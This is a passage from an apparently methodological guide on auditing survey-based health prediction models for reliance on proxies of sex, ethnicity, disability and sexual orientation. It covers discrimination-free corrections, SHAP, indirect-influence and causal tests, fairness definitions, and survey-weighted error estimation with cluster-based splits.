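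Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, which has applied for patents on the method, proposes looking for the most revealing value of each input. The auditor calculates the share of group members among the people who gave each answer and flags the input if the highest share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence that the auditor considers too much. B is the same kind of ratio as those in the table above. A fixed limit such as 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups. It requires a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population but 614 for one that makes up 3%.

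With B = 3, the limit for female-headed households in Ghana is 59%. None of the five answers in the table reaches this limit alone, but the combination does. The limit for male-headed households is 86%, and owning a motorcycle exceeds it, because 91% of households with a motorcycle have a male head. One could not infer this from the motorcycle's correlation of 0.19.

The highest share may be due to luck when few people gave an answer. If only four did, three of them may happen to belong to the same group. Sharma therefore compares the lower end of a confidence interval with the limit. The method also checks only one input at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can each pass and still reveal the group together. The method is a useful addition to the second model but can't replace it.

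### Likely proxies for ethnicity

Education can be a proxy for ethnicity. In Sharma's analysis of Californians in the 2018 American Community Survey, about 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12% of the whole sample. Place is another likely proxy. Le Quy and colleagues cite earlier work in which US postcodes revealed race. In a DHS file, region and interview language could do the same.

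Body measurements are less obvious proxies for race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that body mass index alone predicts race with an AUC of only 0.55. But surveys such as NHANES measure far more than weight and height, and a model can combine small differences across many measurements. Velichkovska and colleagues matched 844 black patients with 844 white patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The median heart rate was 87 for black patients and 84 for white patients, and the median oxygen readings were 99% and 98%.

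The most revealing measurement came from the finger clip that estimates blood oxygen with light. Skin colour affects its readings. A model using heart rate, breathing rate and the clip's readings reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when it used oxygen measured directly in the artery instead of the clip's readings. A device's error can therefore be a proxy. These patients had repeated readings over 24 hours, so a survey that measures someone once or a few times would probably reveal less.

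In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) studied lung capacity, for which doctors have long used different normal values for each race. Among healthy NHANES participants of the same age and sex, black adults' capacity was on average 687 ml lower than white adults'. Sitting height, which separates trunk length from leg length, accounted for 26% of the difference in addition to what standing height accounted for.

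Shah and colleagues then compared equations with and without race. In NHANES, adding race to an equation based on height reduced the average error for black participants by 29.5%. Once the equation also included sitting height and waist size, adding race reduced the error by only 0.9%. In the UK Biobank, a British study of volunteers, adding race to an equation with those same measurements still reduced the error by 40%, so the result depends on the population.

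The study did not test how well these measurements predict race, but it shows why an auditor should not treat every proxy as a defect. Trunk length is physically related to lung size, and an equation that includes it can be more accurate for black patients than one that ignores it.

### Likely proxies for disability and sexual orientation

The evidence on proxies for disability comes mainly from the rules of surveys and benefit programmes rather than from prediction studies. In US data, Medicare coverage before 65 is a strong proxy. The BRFSS employment question includes the answer "unable to work". A column showing that someone else answered the NHIS questions on a person's behalf can also reveal disability. A developer might include any of these variables without thinking of disability.

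The best-known evidence on proxies for sexual orientation comes from social networks. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the finding that the share of a user's friends who identify as gay correlates strongly with the user's own orientation. Health surveys rarely list friends, but many list each household member's sex and relationship to the head of the household.

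Suppose 4% of adults are gay or bisexual, a fifth of them live with a same-sex partner, and the household list is accurate. The list then reveals the orientation of that fifth and nothing about anyone else. A model that uses it would have an AUC of 0.60 and a BER of 0.40. An auditor who looked only at these averages could conclude that the risk was modest, even though one in five gay and bisexual people could be identified with certainty.

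Household lists also contain mistakes. Suppose a survey includes 10,000 couples, of whom 80 are same-sex, and interviewers record the wrong sex for one partner in 0.5% of the different-sex couples. About 50 different-sex couples would then appear to be same-sex, making up 38% of all apparent same-sex couples.

### Attribute inference as a harm in itself

Guessing someone's sexual orientation, disability or HIV status can hurt them even when the guess is wrong, as it could be for the 50 couples above. An employer might reject an applicant who seems likely to have a disability, or a family might throw out a son they believe is gay.

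Survey anonymisation mainly prevents someone from finding a particular person's record. Agencies delete names and addresses, and the DHS shifts cluster locations, so a stranger who downloads the file can't simply look up who tested positive for HIV in a named village.

This protection is weaker against people who already know the respondent. A Ghanaian cluster has about 28 sampled households. A neighbour who worked out which cluster the respondent was in could use the five assets in the table to narrow these to a few households, and could often identify the right one from the ages of the people in it. The neighbour could then read every other answer in that household's record.

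Anonymisation does not stop people from applying a survey's patterns to someone outside the survey. The Ghana calculation needs no names, and anyone can use it to guess the sex of the head of a household that no interviewer visited. A person who refused to take part has no more protection than one who agreed, because the model learns from other people's answers. Removing a respondent's record would not protect them either, since the pattern would barely change.

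A health model that predicts a sensitive condition is also a tool for attribute inference. Suppose 2% of adults have HIV, and 14% of the people in a model's highest-risk group have it. A clinic can use that group to decide whom to offer a test. An employer who rejected everyone in the group would turn away 86 people without HIV for every 14 who have it. Whether the model does good or harm depends on who can run it and on which data, so its developer needs to control access to both the model and the survey file.

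The auditor's second model carries a similar risk, because it is built to guess a protected attribute. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) warns that proxies can compromise privacy and recommends using them only to assess and improve fairness. An auditor can publish the AUC and the names of the most revealing columns, keep individual guesses out of the report, and delete the model after the audit. If people face prison or violence because of the attribute, even that list of columns could help someone build the same model, so the auditor may have to share the list only with the developer.

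## Testing whether a model relies on those answers

A health model can receive inputs that reveal a protected attribute without relying on them. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure from age alone does not use the bicycle column, however much that column reveals about the sex of the household head. A model can also use a revealing answer for a good reason. Charcoal smoke harms the lungs of both men and women, so a model of lung disease should use cooking fuel as an input, even though charcoal is a proxy for a female household head in Ghana.

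A difference in predictions between groups does not prove reliance either. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a constructed example in which the permitted inputs correlate with group membership but also explain the outcome completely. The best prediction involves no guess about anyone's group, yet it still correlates with group membership. An auditor therefore needs a test that distinguishes guessing the group from using the inputs as evidence about health.

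### What an unaware model predicts

Let x be a person's answers and a their group. A well-trained unaware model predicts

P(ill | x) = Σ P(ill | x, a) × P(a | x)

where the sum covers all groups. The prediction is the average of the groups' risks, weighted by the probability that someone with these answers belongs to each group.

Suppose that, among the Ghanaian households whose answers give a 66% probability of a female head, people have a hypothetical 20% risk of some illness if the head is a woman and 10% if the head is a man. Of every 100 people in these households, an average of 0.66 × 20 + 0.34 × 10 = 16.6 are ill. A model that never receives the head's sex will therefore learn to predict 16.6%. That prediction incorporates the 66% probability of a female head, even though nobody programmed the model to estimate it.

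Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, remove the guess by replacing P(a | x) with the group's share of the population, P(a). About 32% of all households in the survey have a female head, so the corrected prediction is 0.32 × 20% + 0.68 × 10% = 13.2%. The difference of 3.4 percentage points measures the model's reliance on proxies for the head's sex. With two groups, a and b, it equals

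[P(a | x) − P(a)] × [P(ill | x, a) − P(ill | x, b)]

or 0.34 × 10 points in the example. The difference is zero if either bracket is zero. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, accordingly give two conditions for this kind of reliance: the inputs must carry information about the group, and people with the same inputs must have different risks in different groups.

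The second condition can fail even when the inputs reveal the group almost perfectly. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the unaware and corrected predictions are the same when group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond the inputs. The lung equations studied by Shah and colleagues come close to this case in NHANES but not in the UK Biobank, so the same body measurements could act as proxies in one population but not the other.

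The correction makes predictions less accurate. Among people whose households give these answers, 16.6% are ill, but the corrected figure is 13.2%. An auditor can use the corrected figure to measure how much the model relies on these answers without recommending that figure for decisions about patients.

### A worked example with two inputs

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the correction with invented health insurance claims for 589 years of cover.

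| | Women | Men | Unaware rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims in 133 years (24.1%) | 4 in 24 (16.7%) | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Non-smokers | 28 in 131 (21.4%) | 48 in 301 (15.9%) | 17.6% | 18.4% |

Women account for 85% of the smokers' cover but only 30% of the non-smokers'. They also claim more often than men with the same smoking habits. An insurer that ignores sex therefore charges smokers partly for being likely to be women. In the unaware rates, the claim rate is 5.3 points higher for smokers than for non-smokers. The gap is 1.6 points in the corrected rates, which use the overall share of women (44.8%) for both groups. About 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was therefore due to sex.

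Proxies can also hide a risk. If smoking had been less common among women than men, the unaware rates would have understated the effect of smoking, because most smokers would have been men, who claim less.

### Running the test on a survey

1. Train an aware model, which receives the protected attribute along with the health model's inputs.
2. Use it to predict each test respondent's risk several times, once for each group, leaving the other answers unchanged.
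3. Average each respondent's predictions, using the groups' survey-weighted population shares.
4. Subtract this average from the health model's own prediction.
5. Report how large the differences are, in which groups they occur, and how many people they move across the threshold for action.

The fifth step should use absolute differences, because positive and negative differences tend to cancel out. For example, a household with a bicycle and a motorcycle had a 3% probability of having a female head. With the same invented risks, its unaware prediction would be 10.3%, 2.9 points below the corrected one. The threshold matters because a small difference can change a decision. If a clinic offers tests to people with a predicted risk above 15%, people in the household at 16.6% qualify only under the unaware prediction.

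Part of the difference may arise simply because the two models were trained separately. The auditor can estimate this part by shuffling the protected attribute among respondents, retraining the aware model and repeating the calculation. The shuffled attribute contains no information, so any remaining difference is noise. As a second check, the auditor can average the group-specific risks, weighted by estimates of P(a | x) from the model that predicts the attribute. The result should be close to the health model's prediction. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes a neural network for calculating the correction.

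The test fails when some answers occur in only one group, and these answers are the most revealing proxies. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so the data can't show what a man's risk would be with one. In a health survey, pregnancy and having a same-sex partner create the same problem. With a same-sex partner, for example, the aware model would need to predict the risk of a straight man who lives with a male partner. An auditor can leave such an input out or assume that group membership changes risk by the same proportion at every value of the input, but can't check that assumption against the data.

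Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. If the aware model was trained on data from few members of a minority, its estimates of their risk will be poor, and so will the measure of reliance.

### When an input is both a cause and a proxy

Many inputs affect health directly and also reveal a person's group. Lindholm and colleagues contrast two examples from insurance. In some places, a person's native language reveals their ethnicity but has little effect on their claims, so it acts mainly as a proxy. Diabetes may be more common in some ethnic groups, but it also raises medical costs in every group, so an insurer has a reason to use it.

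Abootalebi and colleagues split the effect of such an input into a direct part and a proxy part. For a change in one answer, with two groups and a constant gap in risk between them, the proxy part is

change in P(a | x) × difference in risk between the groups

Suppose a model predicts lung disease from cooking fuel alone. The risks in this table are invented, but the shares of female-headed households come from the Ghana survey.

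| | Risk, female head | Risk, male head | Share with female head | Unaware prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks with charcoal | 14% | 9% | 42% | 11.1% |
| Does not | 10% | 5% | 28% | 6.4% |

Charcoal raises the unaware prediction by 4.7 points. Four of those points are direct, because risk is 4 points higher with charcoal whoever heads the household. The other 0.7 points (0.14 × 5) are the proxy part. Removing cooking fuel from the model would eliminate both parts, even though most of the effect is unrelated to the head's sex.

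Abootalebi and colleagues studied how a driver's age affected predicted claims in a French motor insurance dataset. The odds that a driver was a woman fell by about 1% per year of age, so age could act as a weak proxy for sex. Across their two insurance datasets, they found small but systematic proxy effects. They kept their models simple to make the split easy to interpret, so a more flexible model might rely on proxies more.

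The direct part is not always causal. Households without a bicycle may have more illness because they are poor, whether a man or a woman heads them. The calculation would count that association as direct even though a bicycle doesn't prevent the illness. An auditor who wants to justify an input as a cause of disease needs medical evidence as well as the split.

Even the proxy part can be useful to patients. If women's households have a higher risk for reasons the survey did not measure, using a model that partly detects those households to allocate tests will give them more tests. The same reliance would harm them if the model were used to set insurance premiums.

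### A single score for the whole model

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, developed a score for any model whose predictions an auditor can obtain, even if its internal workings are secret. The auditor tries to reproduce the model's predictions f(x) from the group-specific risks r(x, a), using weights that are the same for everyone:

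score = minimum average of [f(x) − c − Σ v(a) × r(x, a)]² / variance of f(x)

Here c is a constant, and the weights v(a) can't be negative or add up to more than one. A score of 0 means that fixed weights reproduce the predictions perfectly, so the predictions can be made without inferring each person's group. A score of 1 means that the group-specific risks don't help explain the predictions at all.

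Lindholm and colleagues applied the score to a motor insurer's data, which covered 165,511 years of insurance and recorded drivers' ethnicity in five coded groups. One group had a claim rate of 36%, and the others were between 23% and 26%. The score was 0.0092 for a model that received ethnicity and 0.0028 for one that did not, so leaving ethnicity out removed about 70% of the measured reliance.

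A score of 0.0028 represents a larger effect than it suggests because it is a ratio of variances. Its square root is about 0.05, so the proxy component typically shifts a prediction by about 5% of the standard deviation of all predictions. The effect was also very uneven, and was strongest among drivers aged about 20 in the group with the highest claim rate. An auditor of a health model should likewise calculate the score within groups.

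The researchers then divided the score among the inputs to find its source. The largest contribution came from a variable whose name the insurer kept secret. One of its five values applied to 17% of the high-claim group and to less than 2% of every other group. Two methods of measuring contributions ranked the inputs differently but broadly agreed on the most important ones. A few inputs had negative contributions, meaning they reduced the reliance created by others, so removing one of them could make the model rely more on proxies.

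The score can miss proxies that narrow differences in predicted risk between people. It allows predictions that vary less than the group-specific risks, because a model that gives everyone the same risk can't be using inferred group membership. Suppose risk rises with age, but the group with the higher risk is mostly young. Inferring group from age then makes the unaware model's predictions too similar across ages, and the score can be 0 even though these predictions differ from the corrected ones. If the unaware model was trained to predict average risk, the auditor can detect such proxies by setting c to 0 and requiring the weights to add up to one.

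### Removing inputs and retraining

A simpler test is to delete a suspected proxy, retrain the model and compare the results. If accuracy hardly changes, the developer can do without that input. The original model may still have relied on it, because other inputs may have taken its place in the new one. For example, a model retrained without the bicycle column can use answers about motorcycles and farm land to make much the same prediction.

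A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. Removing cooking fuel from a lung disease model would lower accuracy mainly because the fuel itself affects the lungs, not because it provides information about the household head. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, describe the same problem with postcodes in lending. Deleting both race and postcode shows their combined influence but also removes any other information the postcode provides about a loan.

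The auditor can learn more from the test by applying the correction both before and after the deletion. If the gap between the unaware and corrected predictions shrinks, the deletion has reduced the model's reliance on proxies. If the gap stays the same and accuracy falls, the deletion has removed useful health information without reducing that reliance.

### Permutation importance and SHAP

Most software for explaining models scores each input without retraining. Permutation importance is the fall in accuracy after the auditor shuffles one column among the respondents:

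importance = accuracy with the original column − accuracy with the shuffled column

SHAP explains individual predictions. It divides the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, using the Shapley value from game theory. For input i it calculates

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket gives each possible order of adding the inputs equal weight. The score is therefore the average change in the prediction when input i becomes known.

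Neither method can score a protected attribute that the model does not receive. Auditors can only score the proxies, and correlated inputs make those scores unreliable. Suppose a file has two identical columns for bicycle ownership, and the model uses only the first. For one household, the prediction is 4 points above average because it has no bicycle. SHAP can give two different answers, depending on how the software fills in unknown inputs:

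- If it draws them at random from other households, the first column gets all 4 points and the duplicate gets 0.
- If it takes the known inputs into account, either column reveals the other, and each gets 2 points.

Both answers are mathematically correct. The first shows which column the model uses, and the second shows which columns carry the information. An auditor who doesn't know which version the software uses could wrongly conclude that the duplicate is irrelevant or that the model uses it. In a survey with 20 correlated assets, credit for one piece of information could be divided among so many of them that none looks important.

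If a model relies on two similar columns, shuffling one leaves the information in the other, so both can appear unimportant. Shuffling also creates impossible records, such as pregnant men, for which the model's predictions mean little. Shuffling related columns together solves the first problem, but it also destroys their direct information about health.

These methods are still useful for finding mistakes. If a column that records who answered the questions has a high score, the auditor should find out why. The model may still rely on proxies even if every suspected proxy has a low score.

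### Audits of indirect influence

Adler and colleagues designed an audit that measures an attribute's influence on a model, even if the model never uses the attribute directly. The auditor changes the other inputs until none of them reveals the attribute, then runs the unchanged model on the altered data.

For a numerical input, the method assigns the same new value to people who have the same rank within their own groups. Suppose the woman at the 30th percentile among women spends six hours a week fetching water, and the man at the 30th percentile among men spends one. With two groups, both get the midpoint, 3.5 hours. After the auditor has done this for every rank, men and women have identical distributions of hours, but people who spent more hours than others of their sex still do. The auditor then measures the influence of sex by how much the model's accuracy falls or what share of its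 predictions change.

Adler and colleagues compared this audit with shuffling, using a decision tree trained on the Adult census data. Shuffling sex changed almost no predictions, but removing information about sex from the other inputs changed 13% of them. For race, shuffling also changed almost none, while removing the information changed 8%. In a simpler test, they built a dataset with three columns containing the same information in different forms, and the tree used only one. Shuffling either of the other two had no effect, but the audit reduced accuracy from 100% to 53% for each, close to guessing.

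The method has three weaknesses for survey data:

- It alters one input at a time, so revealing combinations, such as the recorded sexes of two partners, can survive.
- It works badly on inaccurate models. On a credit dataset of only 1,000 people, removing an attribute changed accuracy erratically. Counting changed predictions instead gave smoother results.
- It erases every difference between groups, including those that cause disease. If women have more back pain because they carry more water, the audit counts that effect as the influence of sex.

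Because of the last weakness, a high score shows that differences between the groups' inputs affect predictions, but not that the model infers anyone's group. The comparison with corrected predictions can distinguish between these two possibilities.

In *Disentangling Influence*, Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to all inputs together and to individual predictions. They train one neural network to compress a person's record and a second to predict the protected attribute from the compressed version. The first network is penalized when the second predicts correctly, so it learns to leave the attribute out. A third network rebuilds the original record from the compressed version and the attribute. The auditor can then change the attribute, see how the rebuilt record changes and pass that record to the health model. SHAP applied to this combined system gives the attribute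 a score that includes its effect through proxies.

Marx and colleagues tested the method on a model that simply adds two numbers, x and y, from a dataset that also contained columns such as 2x and x². Ordinary SHAP gave these extra columns a score of zero. With a hand-built version of the compressed record, the new method correctly gave every column based on x the same influence. With trained networks, the scores varied more, and the method attributed influence to a column of random noise for some records.

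An auditor should therefore check the networks before trusting the scores. The rebuilt records should match the originals, and the health model should make the same predictions from both. The compressed version should contain no information about the attribute. Marx and colleagues check this last condition by dividing the average squared error of the guesses by the attribute's variance. A value of about 1 means the guesses are no better than always guessing the average, and a lower value means some information remains. The scores for different attributes come from different networks, so they can be ranked but don't add up to the prediction.

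### Finding a proxy inside the model

A model can also construct a proxy from inputs that reveal little on their own. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy use so that an auditor can search for it in a model's code. Part of a model counts as a proxy in use if it meets two conditions:

1. Association: its output strongly predicts the protected attribute.
2. Influence: changing its output often changes the model's final decision.

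For example, a decision tree might first check whether a household has neither a bicycle nor a motorcycle, and the result of that check is associated with having a female head of household. To measure the check's influence, the auditor replaces each household's result with one drawn from another household and counts how often the final decision changes. If the strength of the association and the frequency of changed decisions both exceed limits chosen in advance, the auditor has identified this check as a proxy for the sex of the household head.

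This definition excludes inputs that are associated with sex but never influence a decision, as well as influential inputs that aren't associated with sex. An input can still meet both conditions and affect health directly, as charcoal does, so someone has to judge whether its use is justified. The paper proves that its algorithm finds every case that meets the definition and no others. This guarantee covers only the chosen definition and limits, and a model could spread the same information over hundreds of small parts, each below the limit for association or influence. The search also requires access to the model's code, which an outside auditor may not have.

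### Causal tests

The remaining tests start from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A simple diagram has arrows from sex to the inputs, from sex to illness and from the inputs to illness. Lindholm and colleagues show that, if this diagram is correct, their corrected prediction is the average risk if everyone's inputs were set to x without changing their sex. If an unmeasured cause such as poverty affects both what a household owns and who gets ill, the correction still removes the guess about group, but the result is no longer a causal effect.

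In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed a test for individuals, called counterfactual fairness. Hardy's *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2023) summarises it for insurance: "The premium would be the same if D were different", where D is the protected attribute. The calculation has three steps, illustrated here with an invented example. A model predicts a woman's risk of back pain as 6% plus one percentage point for each hour a week she spends fetching water. She spends nine hours, so her predicted risk is 15%.

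1. Write an equation for each input that sex affects. Suppose weekly hours are 2 + 5 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + u, where u stands for everything else about the person.
2. Work out u from her record. Nine hours gives u = 2.
3. Change her sex, keep u the same, and recalculate. As a man she would spend four hours, with a predicted risk of 10%.

The model fails the test because the prediction changes by five points. But it passes the comparison with corrected predictions if men and women who spend the same amount of time fetching water have the same risk of pain. The model predicts more pain because she carries more water, without inferring her sex. Which result matters depends on how the prediction is used. A clinic should offer her treatment for the pain she is likely to have, but an employer that used the same score to reject her would penalize her for an unequal division of work.

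Also in 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues proposed examining paths in the diagram separately. The auditor first decides which variables are acceptable reasons for a difference, called resolving variables. If time spent fetching water is the only resolving variable, an effect of sex on the prediction counts as discrimination unless it passes through that variable. Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by changing the proxy instead of the protected attribute. If a model relies on interview language, for example, the auditor changes the language, updates everything that language affects, and checks whether the distribution of predictions stays the same.

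It is unclear what changing someone's ethnicity would mean. Changing only the ethnicity column of a Yoruba woman's record to Hausa would have no effect on a model that doesn't take ethnicity as an input. Changing her ethnicity from birth would probably change where she grew up, her language, religion and schooling, so the auditor would be comparing her with an almost entirely different person. Changing only what a nurse believes about her ethnicity would measure how the nurse treats her, but not the effects of her upbringing.

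Critics of such tests go further and argue that language, religion and shared history are part of what ethnicity is, so a test cannot change ethnicity while keeping the rest of the person the same. Supporters can reply that a test can specify one change, such as interview language or a nurse's belief, and measure its effect. That makes the question clearer, but the answer then concerns only that change, not ethnicity as a whole.

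The diagram may also be wrong. A survey that interviews each person once can show that bicycles and illness are associated, but several diagrams may fit that association equally well. An auditor can repeat the test with each plausible diagram and report whether the conclusion changes, but with dozens of correlated survey answers, there may be too many plausible diagrams to list.

### Tests on health and population data

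The strongest measurements of proxy reliance described above come from insurance. Studies of health and population data more often use explanation scores, which measure something narrower.

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained four kinds of model on US records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction from 2015 to 2019 to predict which patients would stop treatment early and which would stay for more than 180 days. The models overestimated the chance that black patients would stop early. An analysis of the models' explanations found that race and age were influential and that their effects varied considerably between groups of patients. The analysis scored race as a predictor, so it shows how the models used recorded race, not how much they would infer about race from other columns if it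 were removed.

Ibe and Mitrofanova (2022), in *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography*, used the Russian part of the Generations and Gender Survey, which is closer to the DHS. Their models predicted divorce, religiosity, first employment and completion of education. To find sensitive inputs with large effects, they used LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one near a single person's record. They then trained models without those inputs and combined the models. The combined models depended less on inputs such as gender, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

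That result is weaker than it sounds, because LIME scores only the inputs a model receives. If a model switches from the gender column to answers that reveal gender, its score for gender falls although its predictions may hardly change. Comparing unaware and corrected predictions on the same data would show whether the model had stopped relying on gender or was relying on it through other answers. Most surveys record sex, so a developer could make this comparison with almost any DHS or NHANES model.

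### Choosing a test

| Question | Test | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do predictions contain a guess about a person's group? | Compare unaware and corrected predictions | The attribute, recorded for training cases | Fails for answers that only one group gives |
| How much does a secret model rely on such guesses overall? | Lindholm and colleagues' score from 0 to 1 | The model's predictions and group-specific risks | Can miss proxies that narrow differences |
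| How much of one input's effect comes from guessing the group? | Split into direct and proxy parts | Group probabilities and group-specific risks | The direct part may not be causal |
| Can the developer do without an input? | Remove it and retrain | The training data and method | Other proxies can replace it |
| Which columns does the model use? | Permutation importance or SHAP | The model and test data | Correlated inputs share credit unpredictably |
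| Do group differences in the inputs affect predictions? | Indirect-influence audit | The model and the attribute in test data | Counts differences that cause disease |
| Which part of the model acts as a proxy? | Search for proxy use | The model's code and the attribute | The limits are a matter of judgement |
| Would a prediction change if the person's group did? | Counterfactual fairness | A causal diagram with equations | Survey data can't confirm the diagram |
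| Does the attribute affect predictions by an unacceptable route? | Causal-path test | A causal diagram and a list of acceptable routes | People disagree about which routes are acceptable |

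## Comparing a model's errors across groups

A model can miss more cases in one group than in another whether or not it relies on proxies. An auditor therefore also compares the model's predictions with the outcome labels in each group. This comparison requires the protected attribute only in the test data, so it works for models that take the attribute as an input and for those that don't.

### Three definitions of fair predictions

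Suppose a clinic flags everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Most audits then use one of three definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity: the model flags the same share of every group.
- Equalised odds: the model has the same sensitivity in every group, and the same specificity.
- Calibration within groups: in every group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the condition, and likewise for every other predicted risk.

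The invented example below shows how these can conflict. A model estimates each adult's risk of being overweight as either 30% or 70%, and a clinic flags those at 70%. Each group has 1,000 adults.

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 30% | 800 people, 240 overweight | 300 people, 90 overweight |
| Predicted risk of 70% (flagged) | 200 people, 140 overweight | 700 people, 490 overweight |
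| Prevalence | 38% | 58% |
| Share flagged | 20% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 140 / 380 = 37% | 490 / 580 = 84% |
| Specificity | 560 / 620 = 90% | 210 / 420 = 50% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups but does not meet the other two definitions. It flags a far larger share of the richer group and misses most of the overweight people in the poorer one.

No useful model could satisfy all three definitions here. In any group,

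share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, the shares flagged therefore differ by

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in prevalence

This is zero only if prevalence is equal in the groups or the bracket is zero. If the bracket is zero, the model is no better than guessing.

Equalised odds also conflicts with calibration. Suppose another model had a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both groups. Of the people it flagged, 71% would be overweight in the poorer group and 85% in the richer one, so a flag would indicate a different risk in each group. A perfect model would avoid this conflict, but it would still flag 38% of the poorer group and 58% of the richer one.

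*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups when the groups' health differs, so more data would not generally make performance equal. An auditor who finds unequal sensitivity still has to work out the reason.

### Calculating the rates from survey data

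Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, estimate sensitivity as the total survey weight of the people with the condition whom the model flags, divided by the total weight of everyone with the condition. They estimate specificity as the total weight of the people without the condition whom the model does not flag, divided by the total weight of everyone without it. To get a group's rates, the auditor includes only its members in these totals.

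Suppose a group has 100 cases in each of two strata, and respondents in the second stratum have four times the weight of those in the first. The model detects 80 cases in the first and 60 in the second. Its unweighted sensitivity is 70%, but its weighted sensitivity is (80 + 4 × 60) / (100 + 4 × 100), or 64%.

To compute a weighted AUC, the auditor pairs every case with every non-case and weights each pair by the product of their survey weights. The AUC is the weighted share of pairs in which the case has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. When Oh and colleagues did this for a logistic regression model of diabetes, the same model's AUC rose from 0.743 unweighted to 0.775 weighted.

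A group's AUC is a weak measure of fairness on its own because it compares people only with others in their group. If a model halved every predicted risk for one ethnic group, that group's AUC would not change, but far fewer of its members would reach the threshold. The error would show up in sensitivity, specificity and calibration. With many groups, an auditor can report the difference between the highest and lowest group values, as Rafe and Das did for the share of their prediction sets that included the true answer.

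Software can handle survey weights incorrectly. Karim and Hossain (2026), in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, describe two such mistakes in their own analysis of the 2016 NHIS, whose weights average about 3,200. One function treated the weights as counts of people and, without a warning, returned a calibration slope near 10¹⁴ when it should have been about 1. The other mistake made the standard error of the AUC about 67 times too small.

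### Testing on unseen clusters

A random split inflates a model's score more when people in the same cluster are more alike. Karim and Hossain compared random and cluster-based splits in the NHIS, NHANES and a US school survey, and the AUC differed by at most 0.004. Within clusters, the correlation between people's predicted risks was only 0.02 to 0.04.

In Karim and Hossain's simulations, random splits inflated the AUC by more than 0.01 once the correlation within clusters reached 0.2 to 0.4, and random forests were the most affected. They recommend requiring cluster-based splits when this correlation is 0.1 or higher. They cite correlations of 0.03 to 0.71 for village-based surveys in poorer countries, so cluster-based splits are more important for a DHS model than for an NHIS model.

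In *Household-level food-insecurity prediction from experience-scale surveys and open geospatial data*, Osung (2026) compared two ways of splitting the 2024 Nigeria DHS into training and test data, using 39,974 households in 1,380 clusters. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.773 when households were split at random and 0.714 when whole clusters were held out. Logistic regression barely changed, from 0.681 to 0.679.

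The difference arises because all households in a cluster have the same rainfall, coordinates and travel time to a city. Boosted trees can use these values to identify the cluster, learn its rate of food insecurity from the training households, and apply that rate to the test households. Logistic regression is too simple to memorise more than a thousand clusters. Osung warns that removing the coordinates does not solve the problem, because the other shared values still identify the cluster.

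Cross-validation by cluster provides more cases from small groups than a single test set does. The auditor might divide the clusters into five parts, predict each part with a model trained on the other four, and pool the predictions so that every respondent counts towards the error rates. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* uses the most parts possible, one per cluster. It covers 1,600 adults in 16 clusters in Indian informal settlements and predicts each cluster with models trained on the other 15.

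Ideally, each part contains clusters from every stratum. The public NHANES files have two clusters per stratum, so this is impossible with five parts. Karim and Hossain advise using as many parts as the strata allow. If that fails, they would split whole clusters without regard to strata. If that is also impossible, the auditor should report that no valid estimate exists rather than return to a random split.

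Some parts may contain no cases, especially for a small group. Adetunji and Adetunji keep these parts in the analysis because average prediction error can still be calculated for them, even though the AUC cannot.

### How precise is a gap between groups?

Suppose a model detects 70% of a group's 200 cases. In a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 percentage points. With a design effect of 2, the margin is about 9 points. The difference between two such groups' detection rates then has a margin of about 13 points.

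A cluster bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. The auditor draws clusters at random with replacement, keeps everyone in them and recalculates the gap. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Recalculating the gap itself is important because two groups often live in the same clusters, so their error rates rise and fall together.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) provides formulas for planning an audit. For sensitivities s₁ and s₂, a standard calculation of the cases needed in each group is

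n = design effect × 7.84 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To distinguish 80% from 70% with a design effect of 2, the auditor needs 580 cases per group. If 12% of a group are ill, that means testing about 4,800 of its members.

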